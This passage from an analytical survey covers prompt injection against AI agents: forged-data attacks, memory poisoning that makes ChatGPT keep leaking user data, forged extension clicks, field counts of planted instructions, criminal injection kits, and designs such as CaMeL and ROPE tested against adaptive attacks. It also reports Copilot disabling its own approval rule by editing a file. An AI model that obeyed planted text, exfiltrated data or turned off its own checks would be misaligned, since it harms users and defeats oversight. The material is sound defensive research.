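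The fake button failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random labels that an attacker can't predict. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

### How defences handle forged data

Choi and colleagues also added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. Progent, which limits tool calls by policy, did better against these attacks than against the false claims tested in *Beyond Instruction Override*. The CaMeL design tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts its use accordingly.

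| Defence | Attack success | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest version | 0% | 36.5% |

Guard models hardly helped. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck, a guard that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, flagged 14 and gave the right reason for one. It had little to detect because the agent's actions fit the request.

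AgentDojo's existing injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same undefended agent. Choi and colleagues conclude that current defences stop planted instructions but not forged data. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets old attacks that newer models resist against previously unseen ones. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that planted instructions would succeed much more often if someone adapted them. The 49.1% success rate for forged data is still serious, though these models date from 2025 and developers can now train newer ones on examples of forged data.

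An attacker can sometimes use a plain-language lie instead of a forged record. *MobileProbe* (November 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, includes a case where the user asks the agent to confirm a meeting by email. The planted text claims that the sender's phone number has changed and asks for a confirmation at the new number too. The agent texts the meeting time to the attacker. Random labels wouldn't stop this lie, which is similar to the false refund approval that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

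### Memory poisoning

In September 2024 Rehberger showed that an injection could persist across conversations through an assistant's memory. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, text planted on the page made it save an instruction to its long-term memory. ChatGPT then kept sending the user's data to the attacker in later conversations. In 2025 Rehberger did the same to Windsurf, a coding agent, through a source code file.

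A month after the ChatGPT demonstration, Rehberger showed how an attacker could keep control of the assistant. This time the saved memory made ChatGPT keep fetching new instructions from a page on GitHub. The attacker could then change what the victim's assistant did by editing that page, without planting anything again.

Planted text can also persist outside the agent's memory, for instance in an old email that the agent fetches whenever a question seems related to it. Brodt and colleagues consider saved memories the stronger form of persistence because they don't depend on the user's question, and write that such memories guarantee the attack's return. The memories guarantee only that the text returns, because the model may still ignore it, especially after an update.

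The victim has to find and delete the saved note to end the attack. An assistant could ask the user before it saves anything, though this would give the user one more box to click. The attack success rate doesn't reflect how long an attack does harm, because one that works once and leaks data for months counts as a single success.

### Forged clicks and other ordinary flaws

Connecting an agent to a browser or a file system takes a lot of code, which can have ordinary bugs. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that other browser extensions could trigger Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent (also called Claude in Chrome), and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack didn't involve planting text for the model to read.

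Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, which start when the user clicks on Anthropic's website. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a program, but the extension didn't check this. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that another extension could forge the click in six lines of code.

Constantin writes that any extension could do this, but The Hacker News (2026) specifies that the extension must be able to run code on Anthropic's website. By default, the user also had to approve the task. TechRadar reports that Manifold scored the severity at 7.7 when approval was required and 9.6 for users who had switched that requirement off.

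The flaw arose from Anthropic's fix for an earlier one, ClaudeBleed, which had let other extensions submit any request to Claude. In May, Anthropic restricted those extensions to a fixed set of tasks. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) reports that Manifold told Anthropic about the forged clicks on 21 May. The forged clicks still worked on 7 July, eight versions later.

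A better model wouldn't have helped, because the harmful request looked like one of the user's own. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw has a simple and complete fix, which is to reject clicks that the browser marks as coming from a program. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists another ordinary bug, in Anthropic's MCP server for files. The server was supposed to keep an agent inside certain folders, but it checked only how a file's path began, so a rule that allowed a folder called "work" would also allow one called "work-private".

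The same product can have flaws in both the model and the connecting code, so a company that reviews an agent needs to test both. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an injection hidden in an email that led the agent to run the attacker's code in the browser and ended in a full account takeover.

### Is prompt injection becoming malware?

Brodt and colleagues, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, think the term "prompt injection" has become too narrow. They propose "promptware" for planted text that behaves like malware, and divide such attacks into seven phases. They adapted the phases from the "kill chain", a model that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe how hackers break into networks.

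Their 36 cases date from February 2023 to January 2026 and include EchoLeak and the GitHub Copilot flaw. Counting the phases in their list gives:

| Phase | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what it can reach | 1 |
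| Persistence | The text survives for later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets data, money or some other result | 36 |

No case covers more than five phases. The paper lists 22 cases with at least four, though it gives the total as 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. The share of such cases rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Brodt and colleagues see this as evidence that attacks are evolving into malware. But they chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to make each demonstration more elaborate than the last. The trend may therefore reflect researchers' choices more than criminal activity.

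The labels are also generous. In nine of the 17 cases labeled as having persistence, the planted text only stayed in an email, document or similar place until the agent fetched it. EchoLeak counts as persistent because its email stayed in the inbox, as ordinary spam does. Without those nine labels, the number of cases with at least four phases falls from 22 to 17. EchoLeak is also labeled as privilege escalation because Copilot mixed outside email with internal documents, which it was designed to do.

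A few cases do justify the comparison. Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024, made email assistants copy the planted text into outgoing messages, which could then infect the recipients' assistants. Rehberger's ChatGPT attack and Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, let the attacker send new instructions while the attack was under way. In other cases, planted text only gave the attacker access to a computer, and conventional malware carried out the rest of the attack.

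Evidence of real thefts is thin. The paper's main example is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and lost $47,000 in November 2024. The agent was part of a public contest in which people tried to persuade it to pay out, and the winner kept the money. Brodt and colleagues also mention aixbt, a trading agent that lost about $100,000 in cryptocurrency in March 2025. According to one of the news reports they cite, someone caused the loss by gaining unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard, which would make it an ordinary break-in.

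The phases are more convincing as a checklist for defenders, who can stop an attack at any phase. Brodt and colleagues found many defences against the first two phases, but only three each against spreading and remote control, and none against reconnaissance. EchoLeak got past the injection classifier, but it would have failed if the employee's app had not loaded the image.

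## Field measurements and surveys: how common attacks and exposure are

Case reports can't show how often people attempt attacks, so researchers have searched web pages, code projects and job applications for attempts. Security companies have also counted what their own products flag, but neither approach measures the number of victims.

Suppose an attacker emails the same prompt injection to 1,000 people at different companies. Mail filters flag 600 of the emails. Another 100 reach an AI assistant, and five assistants forward private mail to the attacker. Two of those five companies notice, and one of the two loses $20,000. The campaign produced 1,000 attempts, 600 detections, five successes, two known incidents and one financial loss. Reporting it as 600 attacks would greatly exaggerate the harm, but counting only financial losses would miss the four other companies whose mail the attacker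 took, including three that don't know about the theft.

### Planted text on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Many pages that contain such phrases are tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the 27,860 matches and found that 12,075 were real injections.

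The search found 12,075 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 10 per million. Other publications give a higher rate because they use the study's overall total of 15,387, which includes 3,312 injections from targeted searches of two other databases. The 12,075 injections were on only 285 websites. Site operators had planted about 80% of them on their own sites, often by adding the same text to every page.

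Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by what the text asks for. Some count in more than one row:

| What the planted text asks an AI to do | Injections |
|---|---|
| Produce garbage, such as random numbers | 8,469 |
| Leave personal or copyrighted material alone | 4,093 |
| Reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 |
| Do some other task with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
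| Run a harmful command, such as deleting a database | 157 |
| Disclose secrets or its own instructions | 13 |

Most of this text comes from website owners who want to annoy, block or detect the programs that copy their pages. About a tenth is search manipulation. Attempts at destruction make up 1%, and attempts at theft less than 0.1%. Nine of the 13 theft attempts targeted only the AI's system prompt.

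Much of the planted text is also old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. A scan therefore counts accumulated injections, and finding thousands of them doesn't mean that thousands of people have recently launched attacks.

Google searched the same archive, whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages, and published its results in April 2026. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. One page was designed to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading.

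The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't say how many malicious pages it found or what share of the total they were. Most of the malicious text seemed to come from individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. It still expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable.

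Both studies used Common Crawl, so they miss the same content. The archive leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and all private email. A website can also show planted text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler.

### A security company's view of the web

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a more alarming mix of injections. In data collected by the company's products, 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, but 14.2% were meant to destroy data, 8.1% to promote malicious sites in search results, and 6.2% to trigger payments. Unit 42 gave no absolute counts.

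Unit 42's share for destruction is about 14 times the share in Khodayari and colleagues' data. The two samples probably contain different kinds of pages, since a security company has more reason to examine suspicious ones. Visible text was also the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues found that at least 87% of injections were invisible to human readers.

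Unit 42 also rated severity by the action requested in the text, whether or not any agent would carry it out. A hidden comment with an instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical even on a personal website, where the most likely reader is a program that summarises pages and has no database to delete.

One case that Unit 42 describes does look like serious crime. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments contained 24 separate injections intended to make AI ad reviewers approve it. Unit 42 introduces the case as the first real-world bypass of an AI ad reviewer, but it also writes that it knows of no confirmed success against such a system, so the page is good evidence only that a scammer attempted a bypass.

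Other security companies have published similar findings. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists live examples aimed at fraud, destruction and the theft of access keys. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found programs on its platform containing text planted to mislead its detection systems. These cases show what attackers are trying, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because the total number of pages or programs they were drawn from is unknown.

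### Attacks on coding agents

GitHub is a better place than web pages to look for attacks on powerful agents, because the AI systems that read web pages often have few privileges. Anyone with an account can report a problem to a public project, and many projects now have agents that read these reports and can run commands or change code.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI, or 16 per million. Two thirds of these were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Most of the rest set rules for contributors' agents or tried to influence what an agent wrote. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

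The attacks were more purposeful than most of those on the web. In 19 of the 43, the attacker wanted passwords, access tokens or other secrets. In 24, the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and in nine it named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project's setup. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. A hidden comment in the report instructed the agent that checks for duplicates to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

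Other attackers had much smaller goals. One account planted the same text in 11 of its own projects, telling any agent that worked on them to give a star, GitHub's version of a "like", to all of the account's projects. A user of a small game bot asked for a new command that would also secretly award him a million points.

Nakibly and Babo counted attempts but didn't determine whether any worked on the real agents. When they replayed the 43 attacks offline, 19% succeeded against one small model. Their count also leaves out private projects and attacks in visible text, which can include forged facts like those in the previous section.

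Their work also shows how unreliable automatic detection can be. Two language models screened the hidden text in turn. Among the items that the researchers later checked by hand, the second, stronger model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 (3%) were. It had given the other 11 real attacks a different label. A security company that counted the model's labels would have reported more than 20 times the real number of attacks.

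### Job applications

The highest rate comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the study and uses its detectors. About 1% contained hidden text, roughly a thousand times the rate on the web. The text was usually in tiny letters or in the same colour as the page.

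More than 90% of the hidden passages were lists of skills or invented experience, without any instructions, meant to match the keywords in a job advertisement. This also works on simple keyword-matching software, so it doesn't depend on a language model following commands. If only explicit instructions count, the rate falls below 0.1%, or fewer than 200 CVs.

Still, the result suggests that attacks are more likely where people have a clear reason to influence an AI. Job applicants know that software will probably read their CVs, and hidden text could get them a job. Few owners of web pages have such a clear motive. The share of CVs with hidden text rose sharply in 2024 and then fell slightly, but the number of such CVs kept growing because people sent more applications.

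### The fivefold rise in detections

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that the detection rate for long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May, while the rate for short ones stayed about the same. By May, detections of long ones were approaching 1% of the prompts that the security company observed. Check Point's 2026 web page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* described this result more broadly, as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections in three months.

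The traffic comes from Check Point's AI security service and may not resemble AI use in general. Check Point inferred from the length of these prompts that they were indirect injections, because an attack planted in a document usually arrives with a lot of other text. That is plausible, but a long prompt could also be a jailbreak that a user pasted into a chatbot.

The share of prompts that were attacks may be much lower than the nearly 1% that Check Point's detector flagged. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches it but also flags 0.9% of harmless prompts. It will flag about 91 of the 10,000 prompts, or nearly 1%, and about 90 of those will be harmless. Check Point's detector may be much better than this, but when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce most of the detections.

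The rise could also have other causes. Check Point Research notes that prompts have grown longer as companies adopt agents that read web pages and documents, which gives a detector more text to flag by mistake. New customers, an update to the detector or a company testing its own defences could also raise the figure. The increase is large enough to take seriously as a sign that more planted text is reaching agents. It doesn't show that any of the text worked, and the service may have blocked the text it detected.

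### Injection tools for sale

*Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint, which monitors closed criminal forums, describes sellers there advertising prompt injection programs. These programs plant instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invites and web pages, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month. In one sample, a meeting invite contained instructions for the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. The invite appeared in the victim's calendar before being accepted.

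Proofpoint calls these methods "still experimental". One tool puts the instruction in a part of the PDF file that an agent may never read. Proofpoint also hasn't seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. It says criminals have little reason to change because tricking people still works well.

An advertisement shows that someone hopes to sell a tool, but not that anyone has bought it or that it works. Check Point Research describes how the market for earlier chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, grew and then shrank as buyers found them technically weak. If the new tools work, they will let people with little skill send the kind of attack that researchers have so far had to write themselves.

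### How much access agents have

How many people an attack could hurt depends on what agents can access, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of it. According to Menlo's 2026 consumer survey, 36% of people give AI access to their email and 20% give it access to their financial accounts. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents. These figures are self-reported, and "scaling" can cover anything from an agent that sorts invoices to one that pays them.

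Usage data avoids some of these problems, although it describes only one vendor's customers. Check Point Research found that organisations used an average of 10 AI applications a month, many without official approval. A security team can't limit the access of an application it doesn't know about. Check Point also reports that "high-risk" prompts doubled from 2% to 4% in a year, but these are prompts in which employees risk exposing sensitive data to an AI tool, which can happen without an attacker.

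Data from GitHub show more directly that exposure is growing. The hidden notes that projects leave for their own agents became five times as common between June and September 2026. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in 10 projects telling other agents that a change had been approved or that they could skip a check. Anyone who can comment on a project can write a note in the same format, so each additional project that relies on such notes gives attackers more opportunities for forgery.

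None of these figures measures real exposure. Users are exposed only when their agent has valuable access, reads untrusted content and can act without effective approval. For example, someone who lets an assistant read their bank statements but not make payments risks a leak of financial data, but not direct theft from the account.

### Why are there so few confirmed losses?

Few large losses have been publicly traced to prompt injection. Of the two cryptocurrency cases in the previous section, one was a contest that invited people to trick the agent, and the other was probably an ordinary break-in.

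The risk may be overstated. The web scans give this view some support, since they found few attempts at theft and most were crude. Most warnings also come from companies that sell protection. But a low number of thefts doesn't show that agents are hard to attack. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested when they adapted their attacks, and Proofpoint attributes the lack of attacks to criminals still having easier ways to make money. That could change as agents gain access to more accounts, or as tricking people becomes harder.

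Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. The agent uses the victim's own account, so a theft may appear in the logs only as a user forwarding an email. The planted text can also include instructions to hide what the agent did, as in EchoLeak and the calendar invite that Proofpoint found. Even a company that discovers the theft may not trace it to an agent. Check Point Research describes a worm that installed itself inside Claude Code and other AI coding tools as it spread between computers. A victim would probably record it as ordinary malware. Companies may also prefer not to publish an embarrassing failure.

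Hidden attacks are a convenient explanation, because a lack of evidence can never disprove them. A wave of undetected payment fraud seems unlikely, since people usually notice when a large sum of money disappears. Undetected data theft is more plausible, because the owner still has the data.

The evidence best fits a small number of attacks so far, plus an unknown number of data thefts that nobody has noticed or correctly explained. Investigators could estimate that number better by checking agents' tool calls, and the text that preceded them, whenever they look into an unexplained leak.

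## Tests of designs that restrict what an agent can do

Training and filters are meant to keep planted text from misleading the model, but Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 of the defences they tested. The alternative is to assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, and to limit what a misled model can do. Ordinary software decides which tool calls go through, using rules that text in an email cannot change. Pant and colleagues' theorem does not cover such designs, because the permissions are outside the model.

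In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe patterns for agents that do one kind of job. Each pattern makes an agent more secure by limiting the tasks it can do.

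### Fixed actions, fixed plans and isolated reading

The strictest pattern limits the agent to a fixed list of actions. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The model picks the action that matches the customer's request and never sees the result, so text planted in the shop's data can't mislead it. But this agent can't summarise an inbox or do anything else that requires the model to read what an action returns.

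In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes its full list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A stranger's calendar invite can't add a third step or change the recipient, though it can change what the email says. The pattern can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as working through the action items in an email.

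Even a short plan can permit harmful actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Isolated reading gives each document to a separate copy of the model that has no tools and can return only a short answer in a fixed format. For example, if an agent has to collect and email this month's invoices, a separate copy checks whether each file is an invoice and answers yes or no, and another model emails the files marked yes. A malicious file can make the model mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. This design works only for tasks that can be split into separate questions with short answers, so it wouldn't suit writing a reply that draws on a whole email thread.

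### Two models, and the gap between them

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed a more flexible design that divides the work between two models. A planning model takes the user's request and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A reading model handles the untrusted text and has no tools. When the reading model summarises an email, software stores the summary under a label. The planning model can then use the label to have the software show the user the summary, without reading the summary itself.

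Two years later, Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) pointed out a flaw in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model makes a sensible plan, but the address has to come from the reading model, which reads the notes. If an attacker has planted a false address in the notes, the assistant will send the document to the attacker even though it follows the plan exactly.

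### CaMeL, step by step

The same paper presents CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. A capability here is a tag on a value that can record its source and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which would handle Bob's document as follows:

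1. The planning model sees only the user's request and the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the meeting notes, get the document's name and Bob's address from them, fetch the document, and email it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted.
3. The reading model extracts the name and the address. It falls for the planted line and returns the attacker's address.
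4. The interpreter stores the address and tags it as derived from the notes. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool, which allows only recipients the user already trusts. The attacker's address isn't one of them, so the interpreter holds the email and asks the user.

The attack fails at the last step, although neither model detected it. An attacker could instead plant a different document name, so that Bob would get the wrong file at his real address. A policy can prevent this if the file's tag shows that Bob isn't allowed to read it, but not if he is allowed to read both files.

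CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't make the agent take a step outside the program, and that no tool call receives a value from a source the policy forbids for that call. Both guarantees hold even if the attacker controls everything the reading model writes, but they depend on the interpreter working correctly and the policy being right.

Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

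### What planning ahead costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites published results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. In Choi and colleagues' test, the strictest version completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

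AgentDojo also suits designs that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. In the other 91, a defence can look both safe and useful by holding the agent to its first plan.

All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark require new plans. They involve shopping, managing projects on GitHub and everyday errands, and take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction can't finish.

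No attack succeeded against CaMeL on these tasks, but this is not evidence of security because CaMeL completed none of them with any model. It probably failed partly because its program is fixed, and it may also have lacked the necessary policies. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of AutoDojo's tests on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks. Progent also lost most of its utility, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for so many tools, an average of 33 per task.

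### Passing only numbers and choices

Plan-first designs fail on such tasks because the plan may not depend on anything the reading model learns. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* relaxes this rule. The reading model may pass the planning model numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list that the developer wrote. None of these can contain an instruction, because none can contain a sentence. The designers also limit the length of any list the reading model passes, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

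They built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the reading model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The planning model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the reading model turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots. In the bug-fixing agent, it turns a stranger's bug report into a type of bug and a list of suspicious lines of code.

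| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, because a score or a time slot holds most of what they need. A bug report explains what is going wrong and why, and much of that is lost when the reading model reduces the report to line numbers. Finding a workable format for the bug-fixing agent also took considerable testing, and every new kind of task needs its own format.

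The design guarantees that planted text can't give the planning model an instruction, but the text can still give the model false information, such as a top score for a bad product or a line number in the wrong file. The designers treat such deception as a separate problem.

Withheld text could still reach the planning model later if it is stored where the model can read it. The calendar agent copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without showing it to the planning model. Unless the developer strips the description out, the planning model could read it there the next time it schedules something.

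### Checking where a value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read everything and change its plan freely. It restricts only the tool-call values that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment.

Before the agent starts, another model, the router, reads the user's request and some trusted facts about the account, but no outside content. It decides which of three sources may supply each sensitive value: the request itself, content from a sender the user named, or the user's own records, such as past orders. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary software checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a permitted source, and blocks the action if any value doesn't.

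A user might ask an agent to follow the instructions that John has just emailed about their GitHub project. No plan written in advance can cover this request, but ROPE allows values from John's email because the mail platform has verified his address. A stranger can sign an email as John but can't send it from John's account, so the agent could safely follow John's email and ignore the stranger's.

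The table gives results on AgentDyn for agents running Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, against a fixed attack text:

| Design | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| ROPE | 45.0% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT, a plan that a model can revise | 31.7% | 7.1% |
| Progent, a policy for tool calls | 10.0% | 17.1% |
| PFI, which hides outside text from the planner | 8.3% | 7.1% |
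| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

With the other three models, ROPE kept between 59% and 84% of the undefended agent's completed tasks. Guard models also did badly here. PIGuard cut task completion on Qwen3-235B to 8.3% because it often fails to distinguish helpful instructions from attacks.

A restriction can itself cause a leak, even without an attacker. In one of PFI's failures, a user asked the agent to email their SSH keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. PFI had hidden all the addresses, so the planning model made one up and sent the keys there.

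ROPE's results need independent confirmation because three of the defence's five authors also worked on the AgentDyn benchmark and the AutoDojo adaptive attack. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might complete more tasks under any of these designs.

Ma and colleagues prove that if ROPE checks the source of a parameter's value, a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach a tool call through that parameter. Rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't depend on wording. The proof assumes that the platform correctly reports who wrote what, that the user's own records contain no text from strangers, and that the developer has listed every tool and parameter that could do harm. It doesn't show that a permitted value is the right one, so an attacker might still steer the agent from one trusted recipient to another.

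The check also blocks legitimate tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered. Across both benchmarks, 215 of 411 tasks failed without any attack. ROPE had blocked a tool call in 96 of these, and in 83 of the 96, the necessary value came only from untrusted text.

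A weak router undermines the design because it can set rules that are too loose. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 0.3% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the router and 5.8% when Gemini 3 Flash was. Developers can forbid the router from loosening the default rules, and doing so cut the attack success rate to zero with every router tested. Under that restriction, agents with cheaper routers completed at most 18.3% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for the agent with the unrestricted Opus router.

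### Do the restrictions survive adaptive attacks?

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, none of which works by restricting tool calls from outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that most evidence for such restrictions still came from tests with fixed attacks, the kind of test that had made the 12 defences look strong.

The researchers ran their own attack on Progent. By default, a language model can widen Progent's policy on what the agent may do during a task, based on what the tools return. The researchers planted text that presented the harmful action as necessary and already authorised, hoping this model would permit it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and they ran the whole test three times.

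| Tasks | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adapted attack, but this is weak evidence of its strength. The adapted text did worse than the standard attack, and Narisetty and colleagues think that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried one handwritten template, without the search that Nasr and colleagues used. The office tasks don't test Progent because the agent ignored the attacks in them even without a defense. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

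Under attack, an agent using Progent completed 27.1% of tasks, compared with 45.2% without a defence, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Ma and colleagues ran a stronger test of these designs, using AutoDojo to rewrite the attack text automatically. On AgentDyn with Qwen3-235B, the rewriting raised attack success against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% but had a negligible effect on ROPE. Attack success against Progent stayed above 12% on two models, roughly the same as with the fixed text.

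A separate set of AgentDojo cases used attacks that spread the harmful goal over several steps. On the same model, these attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time without a defence, 25.4% with DRIFT, 15.1% with Progent and 0% with ROPE.

The results probably differ because DRIFT uses a language model that reads the attacker's text to judge whether a departure from the plan is acceptable, while ROPE's router finishes before the agent reads anything. A restriction outside the agent's model gives much less protection if it relies on another model that the attacker can reach.

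### What the rules let through

Checks on tool calls can miss attacks that only change what the agent writes to the user. In about 3,400 attacked runs with the fixed text, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of these, the agent recommended a hotel that the planted text promoted, but made no harmful tool call that could be blocked. CaMeL is likewise not designed to stop such attacks.

In another 21 cases, the harm was in the content the agent sent or wrote. For example, a user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The article contained an instruction to send her a link, and the agent followed it. ROPE allowed the message because Alice was a permitted recipient and a message may contain any text. In the last seven cases, the user had relied entirely on text that a stranger could write to supply a sensitive value.

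False information gets through in a similar way, as in the refund fraud from *Beyond Instruction Override*. A rule requiring the refund amount to match the order record would stop that fraud, but someone has to think of the rule in advance.

The security policy is a weak point in these designs. Willison is uneasy about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them hard himself after two decades of working on application security. Labels can also be wrong. These designs usually trust the user's request, but a user may have pasted text from a web page into it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES, another design that labels data by origin, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

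Information can also leak without appearing in any message, through a side channel. If a program opens a certain website only when a private email mentions a merger, the site's owner can learn about the merger from the visit alone. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side-channel leaks in their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger. CaMeL's guarantee therefore doesn't cover every way of learning a secret.

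### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files and connections that its operator allows. It limits the damage if the agent runs an attacker's code, but it doesn't check whether an action is part of the user's task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing every agent where possible and giving agents narrower tools. For example, they would replace the standard "find" command, which can also run programs on the files it finds, with a tool that only searches.

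They expect that a sandbox would not make an agent that analyses a company's database any less useful. It would stop harmful code from reaching other systems, but private records could still leak through the agent's answers and charts. By contrast, they consider a coding agent's usefulness significantly limited if it may use only approved documentation and code, because it can't look up an unfamiliar library.

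The agent must not be able to change the sandbox's settings. GitHub Copilot's approval rule failed in 2025 because Copilot could turn it off by editing a file.

Limits on outbound connections make exfiltration harder. An agent that can contact only two company servers can't upload files directly to an attacker's site. But the EchoLeak attack got data out through an allowed Microsoft Teams service, so an operator has to consider what each allowed service will pass on. The limits also can't help much with an email assistant, which has to send private text to other people.

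### Asking the user

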